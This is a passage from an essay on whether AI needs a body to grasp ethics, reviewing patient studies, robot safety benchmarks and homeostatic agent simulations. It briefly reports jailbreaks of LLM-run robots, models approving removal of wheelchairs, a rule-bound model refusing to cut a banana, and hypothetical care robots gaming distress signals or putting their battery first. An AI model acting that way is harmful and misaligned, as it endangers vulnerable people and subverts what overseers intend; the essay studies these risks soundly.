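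These findings count against Asada's hypothesis that empathy and morality grow out of a nervous system for pain. The twelve patients lacked a working one, yet their empathy scores didn't differ from the controls'. Pain can also make people less sympathetic. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* found that people with complete spinal cord injuries scored lower than healthy people on perspective-taking and concern for others, and that chronic pain made them less inclined to respond helpfully. The injury itself may explain part of this, since it disconnects the brain from much of the body. Still, an engineer who gave a robot pain couldn't assume that it would develop concern for others.

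### A bitter drink and a harsh verdict

Disgust was once a favourite example for people who think moral judgment is partly bodily, and Kuniyoshi's chain from the immoral to nausea relies on it. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and the sentimentalist philosopher Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink and asked them to judge six short stories about wrongdoing. Those who had the bitter drink judged more harshly than the others.

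Later research has not confirmed the effect. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished experiments in which researchers had made people feel disgust unrelated to what they were judging. On average, the disgusted people's judgments were 0.11 standard deviations harsher than those of controls. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would be harsher than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust did nothing. When Landy and Goodwin adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect disappeared. In 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the drink experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies and found no reliable effect.

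So a passing bodily feeling probably has little effect on a moral judgment. The experiments provide less evidence about disgust at the act itself, and their participants already had the concept of wrongness. Prinz also holds that people need emotions to have that concept at all. Testing this claim would require studying people whose emotions never developed normally.

### The same brain region, early and late

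Some people come close to this because they had an injury to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in infancy. This region, low in the front of the brain near the midline, helps people use emotion in making decisions. People whose injury happens in adulthood often make poor decisions in their own lives, but in a laboratory they can still say what a person ought to do in a difficult social situation.

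In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one of them, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. Both scored normally on intelligence tests and grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings. But they often lied, stole, and attacked or threatened people, and they never expressed guilt. They reasoned about moral dilemmas mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, which is more typical of a ten-year-old. The neurologists had also studied more than 25 people whose prefrontal damage occurred in adulthood, and these people generally did not steal or attack anyone.

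The two were also poor at learning from delayed losses. In a card game, they kept choosing decks that paid well at once but lost more money in the long run. After enough losses, healthy players begin to sweat slightly before picking a risky card. The two never developed that response, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally. But people whose damage occurred in adulthood show the same failure, so it can't by itself explain why the people with early damage were so much worse.

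In a later, larger study, Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues gave 50 scenarios to people who had suffered damage to the region at age 16 or younger, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014). Some scenarios offered the person a selfish benefit, such as the satisfaction of harming an annoying boss. People with early damage accepted these more often than any comparison group did. Those injured before age five accepted them most, followed by those injured at school age. People injured in adulthood rarely accepted them, much like healthy people.

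This is the best evidence here that acquiring moral judgment can require something that isn't needed to keep it. The researchers think the region lets children learn from small episodes, such as grabbing a toy and seeing how the other child, and perhaps a parent, reacts. Early damage would prevent this learning, while an adult has already learned these lessons. That supports the second premise of the case for embodiment, that a learner's own good and bad experiences help to teach ethical concepts.

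The people with early damage may still have had the concepts, because the questions took the form "Would you...?" and so measured what they were willing to do. The same people judged normally when a lie would protect others from physical harm, which suggests to the University of Iowa researchers that they did appreciate other people's welfare. They seem to have had difficulty weighing it against their own interests. A robot with the same difficulty would be able to apply a concept but would not be moved by it.

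The effects of early prefrontal damage also vary. In another study of seven people with such damage, five had the expected social problems without broader cognitive deficits, one had both, and one had no significant impairment. Prefrontal damage may impair new learning in adults too. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* describes a game in which people learned to win rewards for another person, for themselves or for nobody. The study included 28 patients with damage to this region, 21 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 healthy controls. It was far larger than most studies of the region, many of which have fewer than ten patients.

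A supporter of embodiment could point out that the two young adults in the 1999 study had received plenty of moral instruction from parents and teachers, and that words were apparently not enough. A critic can reply that their injuries had damaged their means of learning, so their failure shows little about a learner that takes in words differently. An AI trained on text has no prefrontal cortex, and we can test directly whether its training worked.

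### Offenders who can tell moral wrongs from broken rules

People with psychopathy show little remorse or sympathy, though most have no visible brain injury. If people learn what is wrong through sympathy, those with psychopathy should have trouble recognising wrongs. Psychologists have tested this with a task first designed for children. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three distinguish conventional wrongs from moral ones. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even with the teacher's permission.

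In an early study by the psychologist James Blair, a small group of psychopaths did not reliably distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Surprisingly, they tended to say that even breaches of convention would be wrong whatever an authority said. One explanation is that people without sympathy can't see what makes hitting someone different from breaking a convention. Another is that, as prisoners, they condemned everything in order to look reformed.

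*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) reports a larger test with 109 imprisoned offenders. It used a forced-choice version of the task to make strategic answers less useful. Offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance. Some narrower features of psychopathy helped to explain performance, as did variables unrelated to psychopathy, so the result doesn't show that every offender had a normal grasp of wrongness. But it's hard to reconcile with the view that anyone with little sympathy must confuse a moral wrong with a broken rule.

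The sorting task may be too easy, because hitting is a familiar wrong and a person can learn that it's wrong from what everyone says. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* therefore separated physical harm from emotional distress, using volunteers from the general public. Psychopathic traits did affect judgments about causing distress, which standard dilemmas don't isolate. Humiliation is a form of emotional distress, so a learner without feeling might recognise that hitting is wrong and still be too lenient about mockery.

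It's also unclear whether such people don't know society's standards or don't accept them. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that asked some participants whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that personal standards and knowledge of society's standards both play a part. Many earlier studies asked only one of these questions, so they could not separate the two. Few of these people lack emotion altogether. They differ from others by degrees, and they have all been hurt, blamed and disappointed.

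### Moral judgment without a remembered past

Episodic memory is memory of events in one's own life, such as having told someone on Monday that you would take her to the garden. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as knowing what a promise is. People with amnesia often lose much of their episodic memory but keep their semantic memory. The most famous, H.M., could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* quotes the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who found that he was altruistic and courteous and held himself to high moral standards. He told Corkin he was glad that what his surgeon had learned from him had helped other people.

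Controlled studies conflict on whether people with amnesia are unusually reluctant to harm one person to save several. Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, did not find this reluctance. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, did find it. They compared five men with damage to the hippocampus, a structure on each side of the brain that is important for episodic memory, with eleven healthy men. Everyone read 50 scenarios and answered "yes" or "no" to the proposed action.

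| Kind of scenario | Example of the proposed action | "Yes", patients | "Yes", controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Steer a harvester towards the larger crop of turnips | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal | Keep the cash from a lost wallet | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal, low conflict | Leave an injured hiker to protect one's car seats | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Personal, high conflict | Shoot a dying sailor so that the crew has enough oxygen | 33.8% | 65.0% |

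Only the last row shows a clear difference. It covers 13 scenarios, so the five patients gave 65 answers, of which about 22 were yes. The gap is large, but it comes from only five men, all with the same illness. The patients also sweated more than the controls in response to every kind of scenario, including the one about turnips.

McCormick and colleagues asked the participants how they had decided. The controls described horror at the killing, but many then pictured the scene and thought about the lives it would save. They also worked out policies as they went along, for example that an elected leader may have to sacrifice someone. The patients went by what felt right in each case and did not report picturing the scenes in special detail. McCormick and colleagues think the patients kept to their first reaction because they could not imagine the consequences vividly enough. People who remember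 earlier cases poorly may also find it hard to form a policy from them.

McCormick and colleagues suggested that their results conflicted with Craver's because of the wording. Craver's patients judged what was morally acceptable, while McCormick's said what they would do, which may be more upsetting. Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, tried both personal and abstract wording and found that it made no difference to patients or controls. Their patients were again less willing than controls to accept the harmful act, except for one whose damage extended into the amygdala on both sides. McCormick and colleagues had raised the possibility that Craver's group also had amygdala damage. The extent of the injury is therefore now a better explanation than the wording, though one exceptional patient can't establish it.

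Even the amygdala explanation is uncertain. Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) found in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* that damage to one part of the amygdala made people less willing to sacrifice one person for several, the opposite of what the exceptional patient's case suggests. That patient may have had damage in a different part of the amygdala.

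Refusing to shoot the sailor doesn't show a poor grasp of ethics, since many philosophers would refuse too. The patients also rejected selfish cruelty as firmly as anyone. The same review of brain damage describes another experiment, in which hippocampal patients learned that a person had done something wrong and changed their opinion of that person's character even more than healthy people did.

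Studies of other memory disorders have similar results. The systematic review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* includes a comparison of 26 people with Alzheimer's disease, 26 with frontotemporal dementia and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew moral norms, but those with frontotemporal dementia, which often affects emotion, had trouble with quick emotional judgments. In *Moral reasoning, moral decision-making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome*, 20 people with Korsakoff's, a severe memory disorder, were no more inclined than 20 healthy people to sacrifice one person to save several. They reasoned less maturely about everyday dilemmas, but memory loss may not be the reason, because the syndrome can also affect planning and self-control.

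We can learn little about promises from these studies. Participants get everything relevant to a dilemma within a minute or so, whereas a promise made on Monday must still affect what the person does on Thursday. Someone with severe amnesia could know exactly what a promise is, sincerely make one, and then forget it. So memory may matter more for living by an ethical concept than for using it to judge cases.

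Episodic memory may matter for relationships too. *Memory as Social Glue* studied three people with amnesia who still understood the rules of friendship but had smaller social networks than healthy people. Most amnesic patients lived ordinary lives for decades before their illness, and learned what betrayal and loyalty meant while their memories worked. Their cases show that people can keep these concepts after losing much of their episodic memory, but not whether anyone could acquire them without it. To find out, researchers need to study people whose memory failed in infancy, far fewer of whom have been tested on moral questions.

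### Colour without sight

Blindness from birth is a better test of how people acquire concepts, because people born blind have never had the experience that seems most relevant to colour. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review by researchers who study abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that they can infer what causes things to have their colours. They can only have learned this from other people.

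Blind people's knowledge of how things look has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and colleagues on how blind and sighted people classify animals by appearance. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants ranked bears above cows. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they didn't use colour when sorting these foods into groups.

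Language may also convey some colours better than others. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of objects whose colour has no function. People have more reason to mention that stop signs are red than to mention the colour of a particular mug. Language can even partly convey loose associations. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

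The sorting result resembles what Chlapanis and colleagues found in language models, which rated shame as emotional when asked but rarely mentioned feelings otherwise. Both the blind participants and the models had knowledge that they used only when prompted. This makes sense for blind people, since colour doesn't help them find a ripe tomato by touch, but there is no similar reason for a care robot to overlook shame.

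Ethical concepts could be easier to learn from words than colour is, because people constantly argue about fairness and give their reasons, but hardly anyone explains what red looks like. The comparison is limited, though, because knowing that a banana is yellow doesn't require a person to act differently. Blind people's knowledge of colour shows how someone might learn to apply a concept and reason about it without the usual experience, but not how they would come to care.

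### A full social life with few words for thoughts

Deaf people in Nicaragua provided a rare case in which the missing factor was language. A new sign language developed there after schools brought deaf children together in the late 1970s. The first children helped create it and grew up with an early form that had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. Children who came later learned a richer version.

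In a 2009 study, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave adults and adolescents from these groups a task that used pictures and very little language, in which someone acts on a false belief. For example, a person might look for a toy where he left it, unaware that somebody has moved it. The adults who had grown up with the early form of the language tended to fail, although they had working bodies, ordinary memories and decades of life among other people. Over the next two years, some of them learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs also improved.

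False beliefs matter to ethics because they distinguish a lie from a mistake. A nurse who wrongly tells a resident that the garden will be open on Thursday has not lied if the nurse believes it. If Pyers and Senghas are right, people can live among others for years without firmly grasping that distinction, and may need words to draw their attention to it. The study was small, and the richer language may have come with new friendships and kinds of conversation. Still, the study is evidence against treating text as a poor substitute for experience, because these adults seem to have learned something from language that they had not learned from experience.

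### Removing one thing at a time

Everyone in these studies had at least some of what supporters of embodiment consider important. The people who couldn't feel pain had felt grief, and the blind participants had touch and company. This limits what even clear results can show. For example, physical pain and emotional distress might each be enough to teach a child what suffering is. A child missing only one would then still learn it, while a child missing both would not. Someone who studied only children missing one or the other could wrongly conclude that neither experience is needed.

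No human being has ever lacked both a body and a lasting memory, as some language models do. These models have also been trained on far more writing about other people's lives than any person could read. Studies of patients can't show whether that training makes up for the missing body and memory.

Defenders of the strong claim can use this to explain away each exception. But they can then no longer claim that pain, sight or intact episodic memory is indispensable by itself, and must specify which combination is. Human cases can't test the most extreme version of that answer, because a child with no bodily feeling, no memory and no company would not live long enough for anyone to assess their understanding of right and wrong.

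## Does having a body make a machine care about others?

Engineers can add the parts of embodiment to a machine one at a time, which nobody can do with people. Most of today's robots are embodied only in the weaker sense, with sensors and motors but no needs of their own. They give some idea of whether sensing and moving improve a machine's ethical judgment. Researchers have also built simulated agents that have hardly any body but must keep their energy within a certain range. These agents are better evidence on whether a machine with needs of its own will help others.

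### Where a robot gets its ethical judgment

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and pictures, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, which pair the camera images from each moment with the motor movements that followed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes one such model, built on Gemma, the company's family of smaller language models.

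Some newer robots also have a separate model for planning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system in which a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles conversation with people, monitors the room and plans the next step, which it passes to an action model that moves the limbs. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company started from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and trained it on the same data plus extra material about reasoning in physical settings. The reasoning model still outputs text.

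In a nursing home, the reasoning model would decide whether to wheel a resident into the dining room in her nightdress, drawing mostly on what the general-purpose model had learned from people's writing and from post-training. Developers can add written rules to its instructions, or have another model check its plans. The recordings of robots are used mainly to train the action model to move. Parada reports that one of these action models can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. So if that robot treats people considerately, it didn't learn to by growing up in its body.

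### What robot safety tests measure

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the first of several tests named ASIMOV, after the novelist whose laws Balkenius and colleagues criticised. They began with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous addition to each one, such as a chainsaw on the table or a small child beside the robot, and an image generator edited it in. The model then wrote several situations and instructions for the new picture. For example, cutting off a table leg with the chainsaw might be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing away dinner.

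Other questions came from dilemmas, many based on science fiction, and from American hospitals' injury reports, which a model rewrote as scenes from just before the accident. People voted on whether 1,140 of the instructions were undesirable, and a model's score was how often it agreed with the voters. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the hospital scenes, Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo each scored about 90%.

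Written rules helped a little. Sermanet and colleagues put a list of rules, which they call a constitution, before each question and asked whether the instruction violated it. Asimov's three laws raised agreement to 85.1%, and the best list written and amended by a model raised it to 87.7%. But the rules could also mislead. In a live trial over video, a model with such a constitution objected to cutting a banana because of a rule to protect fragile items.

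Another experiment gave supporters of embodiment better grounds for concern. Sermanet and colleagues told the model to act as a "bad" person who takes good for bad and bad for good. Without a constitution, its agreement with people dropped from 83.6% to 33.6%. With the best constitution, which was about 298,000 characters long, agreement was still 80.9%. But the model was following instructions, as a person playing a villain would, which weakens the argument that someone who had learned what hurts by being hurt would not change their verdicts because of a paragraph. The version without a constitution was also at a disadvantage because it was asked a vaguer question.

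### A body described in a sentence

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, made a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. In one scene, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity, and judge whether alerting the grandmother would reduce the risk. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the injury correctly in 92.3% of the written scenes on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, with a top score of 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 also did much worse with video than with text, by 27% and 40% respectively, while the difference for Gemini was much smaller.

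Another part of the test came closer to measuring whether a model understands its own body, although the body was only described in the instructions. Jindal and colleagues told each model that it was, for example, a robot that couldn't lift more than 20 kilograms, then showed it a picture and asked it to point to the objects it could safely handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers included an object the robot couldn't safely handle. Mistakes about the shape and type of the gripper were among the most common.

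A robot that had dropped a few things might know its gripper better, so the weak claim is plausible here. But other kinds of training can also help. Jindal and colleagues trained a robot-reasoning model on 200 labelled pictures with worked reasoning, then penalised it for pointing at forbidden objects. It had the lowest violation rate of all the models they compared.

These failures are also weak evidence of whether a model cares. Lifting a resident safely requires judging her weight correctly, which a callous nurse can do and a kind one can get wrong. The tests mostly concern injury, because hospitals record injuries. They therefore tend to miss other harms, such as humiliating a resident by announcing across the dining room that she needs a clean pad.

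In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues studied cases more closely related to dignity. They asked language models about tasks that someone might give a robot, and most of the models approved of taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who rely on these aids have compared losing one to having a leg broken. Some models also rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife or to photograph someone in the shower without consent.

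Many people who can walk also see a wheelchair as furniture, as the models did. They usually stop once a wheelchair user explains the mistake, and text can convey that explanation. This weakens the case a supporter of embodiment might make, that the models failed because they had never needed to get anywhere. The models in the study are also old by now, so their failure doesn't tell us what a current one would approve.

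### Newer robots

Tests of newer systems look more at what a model does when it controls a robot. Parada describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognizes impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that their model stops a humanoid robot when somebody comes near and restarts it only once the area is clear. This is useful in a corridor full of people with walking frames, but it doesn't show that the model cares about them, since lift doors also stop for people.

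Robots have also become harder to trick. Sermanet and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which attackers got past the safeguards of robots run by language models every time. By November 2026, when Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company had a test for such attacks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports the company's figure of 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. Resisting manipulation is good in a care robot, but it doesn't show how well the robot would act when nobody was trying to manipulate it. In its terms for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare.

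### The same model, before and after robot training

The most informative comparison would give a body to one of two identical models and test both on the same ethical questions. Google has made partly similar comparisons. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with a version given extra robotics training, and the two agreed with people's safety judgments about equally often. In 2026, Google DeepMind found that Gemini Robotics ER 2 followed the company's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it came from. Gemini Robotics ER 2 also made large gains in following safety instructions and watching out for people nearby.

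These comparisons vary a model's training, not whether it has a body. A model can complete the extra training and answer the ASIMOV questions without ever moving an arm. The results suggest that robotics training improves the specific skills it covers but leaves the model's general judgment largely unchanged. They can't rule out that months of lifting, washing and feeding people would do more, if the model kept learning from what happened.

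A machine's answers to questions may be a poor guide to how it acts. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, calls text-based tests useful but limited, because they cover little of what can go wrong when a robot carries out a plan. A robot that has dropped a resident can't start the episode again, and the survey points out that recovering from a physical mistake is different from resetting a simulation.

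### Machines that can be harmed

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio would not expect much from any of these robots, since none of them has anything at stake. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), they propose machines that have needs. Engineers usually judge a machine by whether it reaches its goals, but Man and Damasio ask whose goals they are. A living thing has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep its body in a state that lets it survive. On Damasio's theory, feelings are how a mind registers how well that is going.

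Man and Damasio propose robots made of soft materials full of sensors, which could be damaged and could detect the damage in detail. Such a robot would have to look after itself, and it could use its internal states to evaluate its actions. They think it could have something equivalent to feelings and might cope better with situations its designers had not foreseen.

They don't think this would be enough to make a robot kind. They suggest two provisional rules for a well-behaved robot, that it should feel good and that it should feel empathy. They expect ethical behaviour to come from an obligatory link between the robot's feelings and other people's. A body would give the robot feelings, but someone would still have to build that link.

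Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argued for the proposal more urgently in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023). They distinguish between cognitive empathy, which is knowing what state another person is in, and affective empathy, which is having one's own state changed by it. They argue that most work on artificial empathy has produced the cognitive kind or an outward show of concern. In their view, a machine with strong cognitive empathy but no affective empathy would behave like a sociopath. They conclude that AI needs both kinds, and that it can have them only if it is itself vulnerable.

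### Sharing food through a mesh

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested part of this argument in simulation. They based the simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach. In the simplest version, one agent (the possessor) has food, while its partner has none and can't do anything.

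Each agent is either fed or hungry. At every step, a fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it gets food. The agent with the food can either eat it, which guarantees that this agent is fed, or pass it, which guarantees that its partner is fed. If either agent is hungry for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and a new one begins.

An agent's drive, D, measures how far it is from the state it should be in. Yoshida and Man calculate it from how desirable they take each state to be, with 0.95 for fed and 0.05 for hungry. The drive is the negative natural logarithm of that number, so it is 0.051 for a fed agent and 2.996 for a hungry one. The agent earns reward when its drive falls:

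r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

Here D_t is the drive now, D_{t+1} is the drive one step later, and β is a positive constant that sets the size of the rewards. An agent gets a positive reward when it becomes fed, a negative reward when it becomes hungry, and no reward when its state doesn't change.

To give the possessor affective empathy, Yoshida and Man add part of its partner's drive to its own:

D = D_self + wD_partner, with w = 0.5

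The possessor then counts its partner's hunger half as heavily as its own. To give it cognitive empathy, they let it see whether its partner is hungry. They ran each of the four resulting conditions 20 times.

| Condition | Sees the partner's state | Shares the partner's drive | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Hardly ever to pass food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Hardly ever to pass food |
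| Affective | No | Yes | To pass food often, without regard to need |
| Full | Yes | Yes | To pass food mainly when the partner was hungry |

Only in the affective and full conditions did both agents stay alive for long.

### One step by hand

Suppose β is 1, the possessor is fed and its partner is hungry. If the possessor eats, it stays fed and its partner stays hungry. Neither drive changes, so eating is worth 0 whether or not the drives are coupled.

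If the possessor passes the food, it runs a 10% risk of going hungry itself. Without coupling, nothing else counts:

0.1 × (0.051 − 2.996) ≈ −0.29

With coupling, the possessor also gains half of the fall in its partner's drive:

0.5 × (2.996 − 0.051) ≈ +1.47

These add up to about +1.18. The agent holding the food therefore does better by eating it when uncoupled and by passing it when coupled. Seeing the partner's hunger changes neither sum, which is why cognitive empathy alone made no difference.

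The same arithmetic explains why the agents in the full condition were selective. When the partner is already fed, the possessor still loses 0.29 by passing food and gains nothing. If it eats instead, the partner has its usual 10% risk of going hungry, and half of that loss is only about 0.15. Eating is therefore the better choice, but a possessor that can't see its partner doesn't know when this is so, and it passes too much food to be safe. A care robot with affective empathy alone would similarly keep helping people who didn't need it, because it couldn't tell who did.

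The possessor's behavior depends heavily on w. A fed possessor that looks one step ahead will feed its hungry partner whenever w is above 0.1. If w were −0.5, passing the food would be worth about −1.77, and the possessor would be rewarded whenever a fed partner went hungry. Changing the sign of w leaves the agent's needs and its view of its partner the same, so the equation can also describe a torturer who knows what hurts.

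### Need alone did not lead to helping

In the food-sharing simulation, need could not have led to helping. The possessor is always better off eating, as Yoshida and Man point out before running the simulation, and nothing that happens to the partner affects the possessor's reward. The first two rows of the table confirm that the program works as designed and make the logic of the argument clear, but they aren't a discovery about bodies.

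In a more demanding simulation, both agents can roam a field, collect food and give it to each other. An agent whose energy falls too low can't move until the other feeds it. Accidents can also immobilise either agent. Each agent therefore has a practical interest in the other's survival, which resembles Cruz's second condition for morality, that nobody flourishes fully alone. Even so, helping emerged only when Yoshida and Man coupled the agents' drives. In one of those runs, an agent fetched food for a partner that had run out of energy, and the partner could move again.

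This is better evidence that vulnerability and mutual dependence don't produce helping by themselves, but the agents were also very short-sighted. They multiplied a reward's value by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward 500 steps away was worth less than 1% of an immediate one. Each agent had an accident only once in about 2,000 steps on average, so the prospect of needing a favour in return was worth very little to them. Agents that looked further ahead might have learned to help each other out of self-interest. A resident would have reason to worry about a robot that helped only in return for favours, because she may never be able to do anything for it.

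Where the agents did help, their designers had given them the motive. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, which reports an earlier version of the experiment, Yoshida and Man (2024) describe the coupling as a hypothetical term they added to the reward. They conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

The agent's own need works against helping in these calculations. If a designer deleted D_self and left only the partner's drive, passing food to a hungry partner would be worth 1.47 instead of 1.18, but the possessor would never have a reason to eat. Man and Damasio could object that such an agent would only be reducing a number somebody had chosen for it, whereas a vulnerable agent's needs are not arbitrary. That is true of the agents in the field, which lose the ability to act when their energy runs low, but not of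 the coupling, because the partner's hunger matters to the possessor only through a number that somebody chose.

### Reading a partner's expression

People can't directly observe each other's energy levels, so Yoshida and Man also had the possessor infer its partner's state from its expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed network generates from each agent's internal state. The possessor has access to its own state and expression, so it learns to infer the state from the expression and then does the same with its partner's expression. This resembles the "like me" hypothesis that Pitti took from developmental psychology.

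Yoshida and Man tested this in a corridor where the possessor had to carry food from one end to a partner trapped at the other. When the possessor could read its partner's state but didn't share its drive, episodes lasted about 340 to 360 steps. A partner that started at its ideal energy level and was never fed would last about 333 steps, so the possessor was reading its partner's hunger and doing almost nothing about it. When the possessor used what it had decoded both as information and as part of its own drive, episodes averaged 2,812 steps. With an untrained decoder, the same agent averaged 1,182 steps, with wide variation between runs. They had not expected an untrained decoder to help at all and can't yet fully explain why it did.

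Here the agent's own internal states give it examples of what an expression means, without anyone having to label them. But this works because both agents express their states in exactly the same way. Yoshida and Man defend that assumption for animals of the same species, but it fails for a care robot. The robot might learn that it slows down and dims its lights when its battery is low, but that won't help it recognise shame in a resident who has gone red and is looking at her plate.

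The robot would have to learn what people's expressions mean by watching people, asking them or reading about them. This seems possible, since the patients who had never felt pain were about as likely as anyone else to see it in a face. But a machine that can learn to read people this way does not need similar states of its own to do so.

### Sharing distress is not yet ethics

A coupled agent is motivated by its partner's hunger but makes no judgments, which makes it almost the reverse of the amoralist, who makes correct moral judgments but isn't motivated by them. It has no concept of helping, and nothing in the simulation corresponds to a promise, an insult or a fair share.

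A robot that did have such concepts would not always act on them, even with the coupling added. On Thursday, the resident who was promised a trip to the garden may be waiting patiently while a nurse panics about the laundry. A robot that responded to visible distress would go to the nurse. With several residents to look after, it would tend to serve whoever looked most upset, and those who suffer quietly would wait longest. The dining room is a better case for coupling, because a robot that shared the resident's embarrassment would have a reason to lower its voice next time, but only if she showed that she was embarrassed.

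A robot that infers distress from faces reduces its own drive when a person looks better, even if she feels no better. Yoshida and Man's agents could change their partner's expression only by feeding it, but a robot in a nursing home would have other options. For example, it could turn a distressed resident's chair towards the wall so that it no longer saw her face.

### Innate drives and a good upbringing

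Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns as brains do, would not be surprised that the designers had to supply the motive. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, acquires almost all its knowledge during a person's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved drives and provides the rewards that steer the learning. Byrnes thinks that some of these innate drives are social and that people's kindness depends on them.

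On this view, neither a body nor a good upbringing can replace the drives. An AI that learned like a brain but lacked them could grow up in a loving family and come to understand its parents very well, but it would use that understanding to pursue whatever its own rewards favoured. A body would add needs such as energy and repair, but these would concern only the AI itself, like the needs of Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents. Crocodiles have bodies that can be hurt and live for decades, and nobody thinks this is making them compassionate.

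Byrnes also addresses a version of the grounding problem. The cortex forms its own representations as it learns, so evolution couldn't have specified in advance which of them would stand for a friend's disappointment. This makes it hard to explain how an innate drive could respond to that disappointment. Byrnes tentatively suggests that thinking about another person's feeling briefly evokes a faint version of it in oneself, which the innate system can detect. Yoshida and Man's decoder relies on a similar idea and also depends on shared machinery.

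The two young adults with early prefrontal damage fit part of this account, because good homes didn't make up for whatever they lacked. But their injuries were in the cortex, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning system, so we can't tell from their cases whether innate social drives were what they lacked.

Upbringing may still determine what the drives are directed at. A wish for other people's approval can make a child gentle in one household and a bully in another. Whether someone finds it humiliating to be washed by a stranger depends on customs that could not be built into any drive. So Byrnes could be right about why people care, but his account would still need a long education to explain what they count as harm.

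It's less clear how far the argument applies to language models. Byrnes mainly discusses machines that learn from scratch by reinforcement. A language model learns to continue text written by people who had social drives, and post-training then rewards it for considerate answers. It may acquire habits of consideration without the drives that produced them in people. Such habits may be less dependable than a drive when being considerate requires a sacrifice, as they were in several models that Reblitz-Richardson tested. To correct this, a designer would need to give the model a better motive, which adding a body wouldn't do.

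### Machines that protect themselves or suffer

Giving a machine needs also gives it a reason to put itself first. When both agents in the food-sharing simulation are hungry, eating is worth about 2.94 to the agent holding the food, and passing it is worth half that, even with the coupling. Looking one step ahead, the agent eats and lets its partner wait. It would pass the food only if w were above 1, meaning that it counted its partner's hunger more heavily than its own. A care robot with a low battery and a resident lying on the floor would face the same choice, and its designers would have created the conflict by making the battery matter to it.

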